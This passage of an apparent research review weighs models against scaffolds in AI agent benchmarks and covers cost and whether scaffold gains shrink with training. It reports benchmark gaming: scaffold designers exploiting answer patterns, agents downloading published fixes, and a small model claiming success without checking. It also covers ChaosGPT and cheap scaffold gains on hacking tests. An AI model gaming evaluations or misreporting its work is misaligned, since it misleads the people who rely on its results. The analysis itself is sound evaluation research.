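Across all 166 runs, the model accounted for 53% of the variance in ability, the scaffold for 38%, and the particular pairing of the two for 9%. Bulut considers this split unreliable because 93 of the 111 models appear in only one scaffold and 39 of the 65 scaffolds ran only one model. When a model and a scaffold appear only with each other, the data cannot separate their effects, so the estimated split depends largely on the statistical method's assumptions.

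Bulut therefore repeated the analysis on 35 runs in which every model appears in at least two scaffolds and every scaffold appears with at least two models. The split changed to 81% for the model, 14% for the scaffold and 5% for the pair. These runs cover only ten models and ten scaffolds, so the margins are wide: 54% to 93% for the model, 2% to 39% for the scaffold and 2% to 14% for the pair. The pairing clearly mattered in some cases. An agent from the software company EPAM solved 53% of the tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best result for that model. The same agent solved only 26% with GPT-4o, which solved 38% to 39% in two other scaffolds.

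Terminal-Bench 2.0 allows a firmer estimate, since more than half of its 55 models appear in several scaffolds and most agents tried each task five times. Across 143 runs, the model accounted for 88% of the variance in scores (uncertainty range 82% to 93%), the scaffold for 8% (4% to 14%), and the particular pairing of model and scaffold for 4% (2% to 6%).

Bulut also tested how well these effects predict runs left out of the analysis. When the model and scaffold had each appeared in other runs but never together, the predicted score on Terminal-Bench was off by 4.1 percentage points on average. Averaging the same model's other runs was almost as accurate, with an error of 4.9 points. On SWE-bench Verified, that average was slightly more accurate than the prediction, with an error of 7.2 points against 7.4, so knowing the scaffold did not help there.

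The pair effect includes luck and differences that the leaderboard does not record, such as a newer version of a scaffold, as well as true interaction between model and scaffold. It is also sensitive to bad data. Two runs had files that wrongly marked most or all tasks as failed, and including them would have raised the pair variance more than fivefold. Bulut warns that none of the effects is causal, because teams choose models and scaffolds together. A team that pays for the strongest model may also put more work into its scaffold.

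### Studies that find large scaffold effects

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard records accuracy and cost on nine benchmarks. It usually runs a model in one general-purpose scaffold and in another built for the benchmark. Using this data, Gundlach and colleagues found that scaffolds explain more of the variation in performance at a given price than models do. They first predicted accuracy from cost and benchmark alone, which explained about half of the variation. Adding the name of the scaffold improved the prediction more than adding the name of the model did.

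Comparing agents at equal cost affects this result because better models usually cost more, so they lose part of their advantage. A scaffold that reaches the same answers with fewer tokens keeps its full advantage.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (*Agent Evaluation Reliability*, 2026) analysed accuracy alone on the same leaderboard. They could not tell whether accuracy varied more between models or between scaffolds, and put the odds at about even. Most of the benchmarks had only two scaffolds, which also limits how reliably the leaderboard can rank models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the reliability of its rankings is 0.94 to 0.99 for complete agents but only 0.15 to 0.84 for the models inside them, depending on the benchmark. Adding similar tasks, however many, would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.10.

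In their May 2026 paper on disclosing scaffolds, Zhang and colleagues argue that the scaffold often matters more than the model when tasks are long and models are about equally good. They ran GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 in three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, twice each. The fullest scaffold had retries, checks and a way of shortening the context, and the simplest had none of these. Moving from the simplest scaffold to the fullest raised scores by 8.5 to 13 points, while models in the same scaffold differed by at most 5 points. On average, the variance between scaffolds was 7.8 times the variance between models.

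### The models and tasks in the comparison

These results conflict less than they seem to, because a variance share applies only to the agents and tasks it was calculated from. For example, we could replace model A in the invented table with a model C that scores 56% in the plain scaffold and 76% in the elaborate one. The scaffolds' share would then rise from 17% to 96%, even though neither scaffold had changed, because models B and C are almost equally good.

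Zhang and colleagues chose their three models because they were close together on a coding leaderboard. Bulut's SWE-bench runs cover a much wider spread of models, with dates from October 2023 to September 2026 and success rates from 0.4% to 79.2%, so any scaffold effect looks small by comparison.

The scaffold's share of the variance also depends on which scores are compared within Terminal-Bench 2.0. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) lists official scores for two strong models in two scaffolds. In Terminus-2, a simple scaffold, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 62.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 68.5%. In Terminus-Kira, they scored 74.7% and 74.8%. The scaffold accounts for 84% of the variance in these four scores, compared with 8% in Bulut's much larger collection from the same benchmark.

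The scaffold's share of the score also depends on the task. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran five recent models in the same four scaffolds on several benchmarks. The models' average scores ranged from 7% to 54% on Terminal-Bench 4, but only from 57% to 64% on TUA-Bench, a test of general work at the command line. On both benchmarks, the gap between the best and worst scaffold, averaged over the models, was between 6 and 7 points. Differences between scaffolds accounted for 2% of the variance in scores on Terminal-Bench 4 and 30% on TUA-Bench.

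| Results | Model | Scaffold | Pair, including luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulut: SWE-bench Verified, all runs | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| Bulut: SWE-bench Verified, overlapping runs | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Bulut: Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| Wang and colleagues: medical tasks | 58% | 12% | 30% |
| Li and colleagues: Terminal-Bench 4 | 88% | 2% | 10% |
| Li and colleagues: TUA-Bench | 33% | 30% | 37% |
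| *LLM-as-a-Verifier*: two strong models on Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 8% | 84% | 8% |
| Zhang and colleagues: three similar models | 3% | 88% | 9% |

The last four rows come from splitting the published scores the same way as in the invented table. Bulut's shares are of ability, which the formula measures on a different scale from success rates, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

Even within one experiment, whether the model or the scaffold matters more can depend on which models are compared. In Wang and colleagues' questions about long patient histories, changing the model mattered more than changing the scaffold across all five models, but the scaffold mattered more among three of them.

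### The scaffolds in the comparison

A scaffold's measured benefit also depends on the baseline it is compared with. Gundlach and colleagues compared most scaffolds with the leaderboard's general-purpose one, in which the model has to carry out every action by writing Python code. They note that many scaffolds would show a far larger benefit against a baseline without tools. The general-purpose scaffold was already a weak baseline for some models. Zhang and colleagues report that GPT-5 solved 46% of a small version of SWE-bench Verified in SWE-agent but only 12% in the general-purpose scaffold.

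Large gaps between scores can have mundane causes. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites a scaffold that scored 19.1% when the software connecting it to a benchmark was minimal and 73.4% when it was complete. *Benchmarks as Software* reports that moving an OpenAI model from Codex to Terminus-2 lowered its accuracy by up to 29.9 points on the corrected version of Terminal-Bench 2.0. The gap closed when the agents had more time for each task, so the model in Terminus-2 had mostly run out of time.

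Liu and Han compared seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, and repeated many of the runs. They blocked internet access because, in 71% of early test runs with DeepSeek and Qwen models, the agents had downloaded the published fix from GitHub. On 45 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified, switching scaffolds typically changed the outcome of 13%, the same share that changed when they ran the same agent again.

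No scaffold was clearly best on average, which agrees with METR's comparison of Claude Code and Codex with its own simple scaffolds. But some scaffolds did better or worse with particular models. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode was 8 to 9 points behind the other two on a larger set of tasks, apparently because it did not let the model continue answers that had reached the length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode was 14 points ahead of mini-SWE-agent on the hard tasks. Liu and Han also cite Starace's experiment on GAIA, which found a significant interaction between model and scaffold.

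Gaps can be larger among less similar scaffolds. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) tested seven scaffolds with three models on 350 software problems, three times each, and found a 24.3-point gap with Qwen 3.6-flash. The nanobot scaffold was 10.3 points behind the best with that model but only 2.1 points behind with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

### Variance and the gain from the best choice

Shares of variance exaggerate differences because they use squared effects. In Bulut's analysis of Terminal-Bench 2.0, model effects have about 11 times the variance of scaffold effects, but a typical model effect is only 3.3 times as large as a typical scaffold effect. On a task that an average agent solves half the time, a scaffold one standard deviation better than average raises the chance of success to about 62%, and a model one standard deviation better raises it to about 82%.

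A weak model or scaffold that nobody would choose can add a lot to the variance in scores without changing how much someone gains by switching from the second-best option to the best. Suppose four models average 20%, 60%, 62% and 64%, and four scaffolds average 49%, 50%, 51% and 56%. The models have about 46 times the variance of the scaffolds, almost all of it due to the 20% model. But someone who already uses the second-best of each would gain 2 points by switching to the best model and 5 points by switching to the best scaffold. *How good is your harness?* and Bulut could therefore both be right about Terminal-Bench 2.0.

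Gains from the best choice are easy to overestimate, though, because luck often contributes to the top score on a leaderboard. A LessWrong post, *terminal bench leaderboard rankings luck or skill*, found that 24 of 25 pairs of neighbouring agents on the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard differed by no more than noise. A top score may also depend on unpublished parts of a scaffold. With Claude Opus 4.6, the agent ForgeCode was listed at 81.8%, but *Meta-Harness* (2026) could not reproduce this score from ForgeCode's public code. The paper's own scaffold, found by automated search, reached 76.4%, compared with 74.7% for Terminus-Kira.

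### What scaffolds do to the cost

Scaffolds with similar accuracy can differ greatly in how much text they send to the model. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. They divided all the tokens used, including those spent on failures, by the number of tasks solved:

| Scaffold | Qwen 3.6 Plus: solved | Tokens per solved task | MiniMax M2.5: solved | Tokens per solved task |
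|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 28,000 | 38% | 37,000 |
| OpenHands | 50% | 841,000 | 46% | 843,000 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 1.15 million | 46% | 1.55 million |

With the same model, pass rates differed by at most 8 points between agents, which could be chance with only 50 tasks. Tokens per solved task differed about 40-fold. The agents averaged 18 to 27 steps, so most of the difference in tokens comes from the amount of text in each step. OpenCode also took about two turns per task without changing a file or running a new command, and each of those turns resent the conversation so far.

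Scaffolds that differ 40-fold in tokens can differ much less in cost. They count tokens in different ways, and the totals for OpenCode and OpenHands include repeated text that the provider had already stored, which usually costs less. Using list prices that account for this, Liu and Han found that the most expensive scaffold cost less than 10% more than the cheapest for some models, and three to four times as much for another. The 100-fold gaps that Gundlach and colleagues found are the extreme cases on their benchmarks.

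The same scaffold may be cheap to run with one model and expensive with another. On Terminal-Bench 4, Li and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra cost $4.66 per task in PI, a minimal scaffold, and scored 60%, while Claude Opus 5 cost $20.28 per task in PI and scored 30%. In DeepSeek's scaffold, Astra cost $19.94 per task and scored 52%.

Lower cost can also raise accuracy. If an agent costs a quarter as much to run, a user can make four attempts for the same money, which helps if a verifier can pick out a correct answer. Studies can capture this benefit by comparing agents at equal total cost instead of on single attempts.

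### Runs that end without an answer

Much of the score difference between scaffolds depends on whether the agent submits an answer. Wang and colleagues looked at the calculation and patient-history tasks, which required the agent to submit one. The share of runs that ended with a submitted answer differed between scaffolds by up to 54 percentage points. On the questions that agents answered in every scaffold, scores differed by only 2 to 6 points in eight of ten comparisons.

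Li and colleagues traced such failures to particular design choices. OpenHands stops a run when the agent repeats the same failing action, which ended 55 runs. In 48 of them, Kimi K3 kept requesting a file edit without supplying the new text. In one case, the model had finished designing its solution but had not yet written any code, and the same design passed the tests in two other scaffolds. PI has no default time limit for commands, so 34 runs ended with the agent waiting for a command that never finished. GPT-6 Astra usually set its own time limits and did well in PI.

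In these cases, a better scaffold removes an obstacle to using a skill the model already has, which supports the view that scaffolds draw out what the model learned in training. But whether something is an obstacle depends on both the scaffold and the model, since a missing time limit has little effect on a model that sets its own. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) therefore recommends measuring how often an agent finishes properly as well as how often it is correct.

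### What every agent on a leaderboard shares

A variance share measures differences, so it leaves out anything that all the scaffolds have in common. That includes the loop and the shell, which a coding agent needs to succeed, whatever its model. Suppose we add a column to the first invented table for models with no scaffold, and both models score 0%. The scaffolds' share then rises from 17% to 91%, although the models and the two original scaffolds haven't changed.

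Some tasks can be used to compare a model's scores with and without a scaffold, because the model can attempt them in a single call. *LongHarness Bench* (2026) uses problems that require reasoning over long texts. Without a scaffold, Qwen3.8-27B solved none of them, and in its best scaffold it solved 38.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 60% to 68%. But on a task about finding equivalent programs, one scaffold, OpenCode, reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy from 44% to zero.

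Bulut's 8% is therefore compatible with the claim that scaffolds create abilities. It means that the scaffolds on the leaderboard differ less in their effects than the models do, but it doesn't mean that a model could do the tasks without a scaffold. The figure also doesn't limit what future scaffolds could add, since it is based only on those that people have built and submitted.

Total scores can also hide changes in which tasks an agent solves. If a model solves half the tasks in one scaffold and the other half in another, its scores are equal and the choice of scaffold appears to have no effect. Hardy and colleagues estimate an 84% probability that success on individual tasks varies more between scaffolds than between models. Researchers need to rerun agents to tell such differences from luck. When Liu and Han reran an agent, the set of tasks it passed in only one scaffold changed.

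## Whether scaffold gains shrink as models are trained to act

A share of variance describes one collection of agents at one time, so it can't show whether scaffolds are becoming less important. If an agent's skill comes from training, scaffolds should matter less over time, because developers now train models to do much of what engineers once wrote into scaffolds.

### What training has taken over

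Reasoning models no longer need a prompt that asks them to work step by step, and the same is now true of tool use. *ReAct* relied on worked examples in its prompt. OpenAI (2025) reported that reinforcement learning on real coding tasks had taught codex-1, the model behind its Codex agent, to keep running tests until they passed. In 2023, an engineer would probably have written that loop into the scaffold.

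Some developers now train models inside the scaffold their customers use. Willison (2026) quotes an OpenAI employee as saying that "Codex models are trained in the presence of the harness" and that this training covers tool use, the agent loop, compaction and repeated checking. Willison had not seen anyone at OpenAI acknowledge this before.

Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in agent. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how it trained Kimi K2.5, an open model with about a trillion parameters, further on code and then ran reinforcement learning in the same scaffold as its product, with equivalent tools. Cursor also penalised specific bad habits, such as writing a to-do list and leaving its items unfinished. Federico Cassano of Cursor says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that some tools behave in ways that are very hard to describe briefly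 in a prompt. Training can teach the model to use them anyway, and Cassano thinks Composer would know what to do without a prompt.

With compaction, training can move the skill of summarizing into the weights, while the step that starts a new call from the summary stays outside. Ordinarily, an engineer writes the prompt for the summary. In Cursor's training, the model writes a summary and a new call continues from it, sometimes several times in one task. The final reward applies to everything the model wrote, including the summaries. If a summary leaves out something important and the task fails, training makes summaries like it less likely. Cursor found that this consistently led to fewer errors than separate, prompted compaction and used far fewer tokens.

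Training moved the judgement about what to keep from the scaffold into the model, but software outside the model still has to start each new call and put the summary into it. This division is common; for example, a model can learn when to run tests, but other software has to run them.

Training inside one scaffold could also make the choice of scaffold matter more, because a model trained with one set of tools may do worse with another set that is just as good. Whether scaffold gains shrink with training therefore has to be measured.

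### The spread on SWE-bench Verified

The most common evidence for shrinking gains comes from SWE-bench Verified. Guo and colleagues collected results in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33.6% to 53.6% of the problems, depending on its scaffold, a range of 20 points. For Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, the range was 4.4 points (73.2% to 77.6%), and the 100-line mini-SWE-agent came within a point of the best open scaffold.

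This comparison is weaker than it looks because the second range mixes two models, and the first may too. The lowest score in the first range is dated June 2024, before the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that other entries used. Without that entry, the range for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 49.0% to 53.6%, about as narrow as the range for Opus. Elaborate scaffolds were not far ahead of simple ones in late 2024 either, since Anthropic got 49% from Claude 3.5 Sonnet with only a shell and a text editor.

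It is fairer to follow the same two scaffolds from model to model. Guo and colleagues give scores for mini-SWE-agent and for a version of SWE-agent with more tools:

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | SWE-agent with tools | Difference in points | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 63.2% | 10.4 | 1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9% | 72.4% | 7.5 | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 67.6% | 73.2% | 5.6 | 1.3 |

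The last column gives the ratio of odds, to account for scores bunching together near 100%. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A scaffold that doubles the odds raises a score of 50% to 67%, but a score of 95% only to 97%. Measured in points, a scaffold therefore looks less useful as models improve, even if its effect on the odds never changes. The ratio of odds also falls in these results, so the ceiling does not explain the whole decline. But the fall is small, the runs did not all use the same reasoning settings, and Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 belong to the same generation.

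Memorization may also explain some of it, since a model that has memorized a fix has little need for a good scaffold. Cursor notes that OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores after finding that leading models could reproduce some of the official fixes from memory.

On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the gap between a model's best and worst scores across scaffolds has not narrowed. GPT-5 scored between 33.9% and 49.6% depending on the scaffold, a gap of about 16 points. The gap was 14 points for the later GPT-5.3-Codex, 18 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 21 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Across the 20 models tested with at least three scaffolds, the median was 13.6 points. These figures exaggerate the typical difference between scaffolds, because the gap between best and worst tends to widen as people try more of them.

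Comparing the same two scaffolds across models gives a different result on this benchmark too. Codex led Terminus 2 by 14.4 points with GPT-5 and by 8.9 points with GPT-5.2, and the odds ratio fell from 1.8 to 1.4. An existing scaffold's advantage can therefore shrink while the full range of scores across scaffolds stays wide, because engineers keep building new ones. None of the highest scores for the three newer models came from Codex or Terminus 2. Time limits complicate this example, since the gap between the two closed on the corrected benchmark when agents had more time.

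### METR's test of Claude Code and Codex

Anthropic and OpenAI have put a lot of work into their scaffolds, Claude Code and Codex, and have tuned each for the company's own models. If scaffolds still added much, these two should beat general-purpose ones. In February 2026 METR compared them with the two scaffolds it uses for most of its time-horizon estimates. One is a plain ReAct loop. The other is Triframe, which before every action makes one model call for advice, several to propose actions, and several more to rate the proposals.

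METR measured the time horizon of Opus 4.5 in ReAct and in Claude Code, and of GPT-5 in Triframe and in Codex. It then resampled the results many times to see how often the order changed. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, almost exactly half. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so if anything it did worse, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Some failures came from a poor fit between scaffold and test. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering to do more if the user wanted, although there was no user. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once followed a four-step plan to the end, found that the solution was poor, and submitted it instead of starting again. Both products are mainly for people who check on the agent as it works, which METR's tasks don't allow. METR thinks small changes, such as a prompt not to give up early, might have improved the results moderately. A shortage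 of tokens was probably not the problem, because giving Claude Code four times as many barely changed its preliminary time horizon.

This result does not show that scaffolds are becoming less useful, though it is often taken as a sign that they are. METR had found no major improvement in similar checks with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in April 2025 and later with Opus 4 either. The difference between a competent simple scaffold and a commercial one was already small on METR's tasks.

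### Starace's experiment on GAIA

The best-known evidence against shrinking gains comes from an experiment with a prediction on record. Before collecting any data, Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, predicted that more capable models would be less sensitive to their scaffolds. The experiment used five models, 53 questions from GAIA's easiest level and 86 from the next level up. Each model attempted every question three times in each of three scaffolds, for a planned total of 6,255 runs:

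- *ReAct* was the standard loop.
- *Planner–actor–rater* used one call to plan, another to act and a third to judge the answer and send it back if necessary.
- *Planner–executor* used one call to write a complete plan and a fresh prompt to carry it out.

On the easier questions, the Claude models behaved as predicted. The gap between the best and worst scaffold was 25 points for Haiku 4.5, the smallest, 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7. On the harder questions, Opus had the largest gap of all:

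| Model, harder questions | ReAct | Planner–actor–rater | Planner–executor | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% | 6 |

A statistical test confirmed that scaffold effects differed between models, but not in the predicted direction.

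The 28-point figure depends on how unfinished runs are counted. All 348 used Claude models, and 314 failed because Anthropic's service returned an error code that its own software library did not recognise. These errors mostly affected the two scaffolds with planners, and the table excludes the 314 runs. If they count as failures, the gap for Opus falls to 14 points and the gap for Sonnet to 10. Neither method is clearly right, because nobody knows how many of the excluded runs would have succeeded.

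The tools are a bigger problem. Starace had meant to give all three scaffolds the same ones, but the ReAct scaffold had a web browser instead of a search tool, and it had no text editor. The two planning scaffolds did have the same tools. On the harder questions, they differed by 26 points for Haiku, under 4 for Sonnet and about 1 for Opus, as Starace had predicted. Gemini's gap of 11 points fits that pattern less well. Most of Opus's 28 points may therefore come from the difference between a browser and a search tool, not from the structure of the loop.

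Starace also ran every model with its reasoning mode off, to control the cost. A planning scaffold makes the model think before it acts, as training in reasoning does. With reasoning off, the models may have needed a scaffold to do what they had already been trained to do, so the experiment is weak evidence of how they would respond to scaffolds in normal use.

A smaller study, *It's Not the Capability* (2026), also found no steady decline. Across its 432 runs, a leading chat model did better with a light scaffold, and a leading reasoning model did better with a strict one. A model with two billion parameters was about as stable as a strong open model, whatever the scaffold. These results count against any simple rule that stronger models need less structure, though with so few models of each kind, they may be specific to the models tested.

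### Scaffolds for small models

*Mingbird* (Wang and Huang, 2026) reports large gains from a scaffold for models with one to nine billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop. On 18 tasks that each had to produce usable files, a Gemma model with two billion parameters averaged 0.82 out of 1 in Mingbird and 0.27 in the best of three other scaffolds. This counts against the view that scaffolds can only draw out what training put in, because weak models should then gain little from them.

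In 53 of the 54 runs that paired the small model with one of the other scaffolds, the agent stopped within two minutes, although it had at least 90. Often it had not produced the required files or had reported success without checking. Mingbird inspects the working folder when the model reports that it has finished, and continues the run if the checks fail. When Wang and Huang switched off five of Mingbird's six controls of this kind, the average score on a separate set of tasks fell by 0.15. Putting the same instructions in the prompt did not make up for the drop.

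Wang and Huang wrote the scaffold and ran the comparison themselves, and the models ran with reasoning turned off. Even so, the difference is large and contradicts the prediction that weak models gain little. It is still compatible with the idea that training can teach models to do what the scaffold does. The Gemma model could produce the files but could not determine when the job was done, which Wang and Huang say larger models can do without the scaffold.

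*Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) compared Mingbird with four other scaffolds, including PI, on models from 0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters. From the smallest model to the largest, the average score rose from 0.17 to 0.89 with PI and from 0.66 to 0.97 with Mingbird, so Mingbird's lead fell from 0.49 to 0.08. But the gap between the best and worst of the five scaffolds was 0.65 with the smallest model and 0.78 with the largest. Whether scaffolds seem to matter less as models grow therefore depends on which scaffolds a researcher compares.

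### Scaffolds that models write

In automated scaffold design, one model attempts a set of tasks, and a second model reads the records of those attempts and proposes changes to the scaffold's prompts, tools or code. The system tests the changed scaffolds, adds the results to its records and repeats the process, then keeps the scaffold with the best score. The weights of the model that does the tasks never change, so any improvement seems to come from the scaffold.

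Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, examined where such improvements come from. They ran three of these systems with 11 models on four benchmarks. Let S(H₀) be the score of the original scaffold and S(H₁) the score of the new one. They also built two further versions for comparison. H₀⁺ is the original scaffold with as much computation as the new one uses, for example ten attempts and a vote. H₁⁻ is the new scaffold without any tricks that work only on this benchmark. The gain then splits into three parts:

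S(H₁) − S(H₀) = [S(H₁) − S(H₁⁻)] + [S(H₀⁺) − S(H₀)] + [S(H₁⁻) − S(H₀⁺)].

The first bracket is overfitting, the second is the benefit of extra computation, and the third is the most that general improvement could contribute. In the 21 cases with a statistically significant gain, overfitting made up 54% of the gain on average and extra computation 14%, leaving at most about a third for general improvement.

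Some of the tricks were blatant. In a mathematics test, the correct option for 21 of 35 questions was the same statement, that another option was true but a stronger result could be proved. All three systems found this pattern and either instructed the model to choose that statement or chose it themselves. On ALFWorld, the scaffold for a 0.8-billion-parameter model grew from 66 lines of code to 503 and solved every practice task without ever calling the model. It had replaced the model, like the scaffold that intercepts multiplication problems. Claude Opus 4.8 had written the code, so the skill came from a different model's weights.

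The results on SWE-bench Verified fit the idea that stronger models gain less from scaffolds. Automated scaffold design added 27 points for a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters and 33 points for one with 30 billion, and little of that was overfitting. It added 8 points for a newer Qwen model, but the new scaffold did worse than the original on fresh problems. It added nothing for Opus 4.8, though a different system designed that scaffold, so the comparison is not exact. But on Terminal-Bench 2.0, Zhang and colleagues cite a gain from 69.7% to 77.0% for GPT-5.4 from the same system that did nothing for Opus. Nobody has split that gain into its parts.

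Models can also be too weak to benefit. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) applied automated scaffold design to nine agents on a planning benchmark. Of the five agents whose plans initially scored at least 0.27, four improved by 0.06 to 0.14. Three agents that started between 0.13 and 0.17 had no gain in score. One of these delivered a finished plan more often, but its plans were no better. For Gemma 4 12B, which already delivered plans reliably, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. A scaffold seems to help most when the model can do the task, but not yet reliably.

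### Teams of agents on long projects

Anthropic found the same thing when it simplified its team of agents for building applications. With Opus 4.5, the testing agent caught important faults throughout the work. With Opus 4.6, many of the same jobs no longer needed a tester, but it still helped on the hardest parts. When the agents built a music production program, the tester found that users could not drag clips along the timeline and that the record button did not record. The engineer in charge concluded that the range of useful scaffolds "doesn't shrink as models improve" but shifts instead.

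The longest projects of 2026 also used a lot of structure. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* describes how dozens of agents working under one researcher took 11 days to produce Anthropic's complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic organised the agents into a team even though it had access to some of the strongest models.

That choice is weak evidence about how much the team added. A single agent with the same total budget might have finished the proof more slowly, and an older model in the same team might have failed. Formal proof also suits a team unusually well, because people can divide a proof into lemmas and a program can check each one. Given Kim and colleagues' results, success in mathematics may not carry over to long projects that are harder to split up.

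### Old tasks and new ones

These results suggest that scaffold gains may vanish on old tasks, which models have learned to do by themselves, and reappear on tasks at the limit of what models can do. This hypothesis would reconcile most of the results.

As models improve, scaffold gains measured in percentage points would appear to move from old tasks to harder ones even if training took over none of the scaffold's work. A scaffold that doubles the odds of success always adds the most points on tasks the model solves about half the time, and those tasks get harder as the model improves. The more interesting claim is that a scaffold's effect on the odds shrinks on old tasks and that new scaffolds restore it on harder ones.

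The first half of that claim has some support. The odds ratio fell for both pairs of scaffolds followed above, SWE-agent and mini-SWE-agent on one benchmark and Codex and Terminus 2 on the other. The evidence for the second half is thinner. On SWE-bench Verified, Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% in mini-SWE-agent and 80.9% in Anthropic's own scaffold, an odds ratio of 1.3. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, Zhang and colleagues report 45.9% in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, an odds ratio of 1.5. The gain more than doubled in points but rose only slightly in odds, and the scaffolds differed between the benchmarks.

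Starace's data seem to give much stronger support for the idea that scaffold gains return at the edge of a model's ability, but only when the scaffolds have different tools. For Opus 4.7, the odds ratio between the best and worst scaffold was 1.2 on the easier questions and 4.1 on the harder ones. Between the two scaffolds with equal tools, it was only 1.1 on the harder questions. It is therefore plausible that scaffold gains return at the edge, and engineers who build agents report that they do, but no controlled experiment has shown it.

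To learn whether scaffold gains shrink, researchers would need to track them across several generations of models. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* calls for tasks that the strongest model does not already solve, at least two model families at every level of ability, and no scaffold so poor that it alone sets the range of results. The scaffolds should also have the same tools and budget, and each pairing of model and scaffold should run several times. Researchers would keep one set of old tasks throughout and add new ones for each generation, chosen so that the latest models solve about half in a plain loop.

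They would also have to test two kinds of elaborate scaffold, one left unchanged since the first generation and one redesigned for each new model. If training is making scaffolds unnecessary, both should lose their advantage over the plain loop, even on the new tasks. If the gains only move, the unchanged scaffold should lose its advantage while the redesigned one keeps it.

*DarwinX* (2026), a system for automated scaffold design, comes close to this experiment. It transferred a scaffold selected with a GPT model to Claude Opus 4.8 unchanged, but did not measure how much of a scaffold stays useful when the model changes, or how much redesign each new model requires. Its developers call that experiment cheap. It would be harder to run on past generations because companies retire old models, as Google did with the model used in the 2024 universality proof. Researchers would have to use models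 with published weights, or test each new commercial model while it is still available.

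## Whether a scaffold can make a harmless model dangerous

What a scaffold adds matters most when the task is harmful. An agent can do serious harm only if it has the ability, access to whatever it would act on, and a disposition to cause that harm. A model that lacks one of these is harmless for now, but a scaffold might supply what is missing.

Access depends most directly on the scaffold. A model may be able to write correct instructions for moving money between bank accounts, but it cannot move any until software connects it to an account. Testing the bare model cannot show which accounts, websites or laboratory robots people will connect it to later. Ability and disposition are harder to trace to either the scaffold or the weights.

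### A destructive goal without the ability

In 2023 someone gave a modified version of AutoGPT, called ChaosGPT, the goal of destroying humanity. The Decoder reported that it could browse the web, save files, run code and talk to other agents, and that its prompt told it to play a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI". It achieved nothing. The Decoder reported that ChaosGPT used GPT-3.5, but IFLScience quotes AutoGPT's makers, who describe their program as "driven by GPT-4".

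If agency comes from the loop, as Herd argued, then ChaosGPT had agency as well as internet access and a destructive goal. It still could not do any damage, which is unsurprising because AutoGPT, on which it was built, could not reliably write a privacy policy for a small website.

ChaosGPT shows that a harmful goal and access to tools are not enough to make a model dangerous, but it is poor evidence about scaffolds around stronger models. Developers have made newer models more capable and have also trained them to refuse such goals, so putting a current model in the same loop would change both capability and willingness. Researchers could measure the model's ability on harmless tasks of similar difficulty and test separately whether it accepts the goal.

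### Cheap gains on security tests

*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) measured how much an attacker with a small budget could improve an agent's hacking ability. The agent used an open Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. The main test had 36 puzzles from a security competition for high-school students, and before any improvements the agent solved 58% of them in a single attempt.

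The researchers tried five kinds of improvement, without outside help or a stronger model. With eight GPU-hours, which cost less than $36, the best one raised the success rate by more than 40%, to at least 81%. That method left the model's weights unchanged, as did three of the others. The fifth retrained the model, so its benefit was in the weights.

Part of this gain comes from counting a puzzle as solved if any of several attempts succeeds, whereas the original score allows only one attempt. If the agent had a 58% chance on every puzzle, two independent attempts would raise the score to 82%. Real puzzles vary in difficulty, so a second attempt helps less than that, but some of the improvement must come from puzzles the model could already solve some of the time. The gain was also smaller in settings where a failed attempt changes the target, so that the attacker cannot start over.

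Security tasks suit this kind of improvement because success is usually obvious. Finding the hidden text in a puzzle proves that the agent solved it, so the scaffold has the strict check that repeated attempts need. Wei and colleagues therefore want evaluators to keep increasing the number of attempts and the length of each run until the score levels off, and to show that it has.

*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) suggests that making a harmless model dangerous with a scaffold could take a lot of money. It tested agents on Cybench, a collection of offensive security competition problems, and on defensive investigations of past attacks. The agents' success rate on the Cybench problems rose steadily as more money was spent on each one. On the investigations, the strongest models nearly reached their best score after about 20 tool calls. A test with a small budget may therefore underestimate a model's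 ability to attack more than its ability to defend.

These results show that a developer who tests a model in one plain scaffold can miss much of its dangerous ability, but not that scaffolds created that ability. Running an older model in the same scaffolds, on the same budget, would show how much of the danger comes from the new model.

### Safety scores in four set-ups

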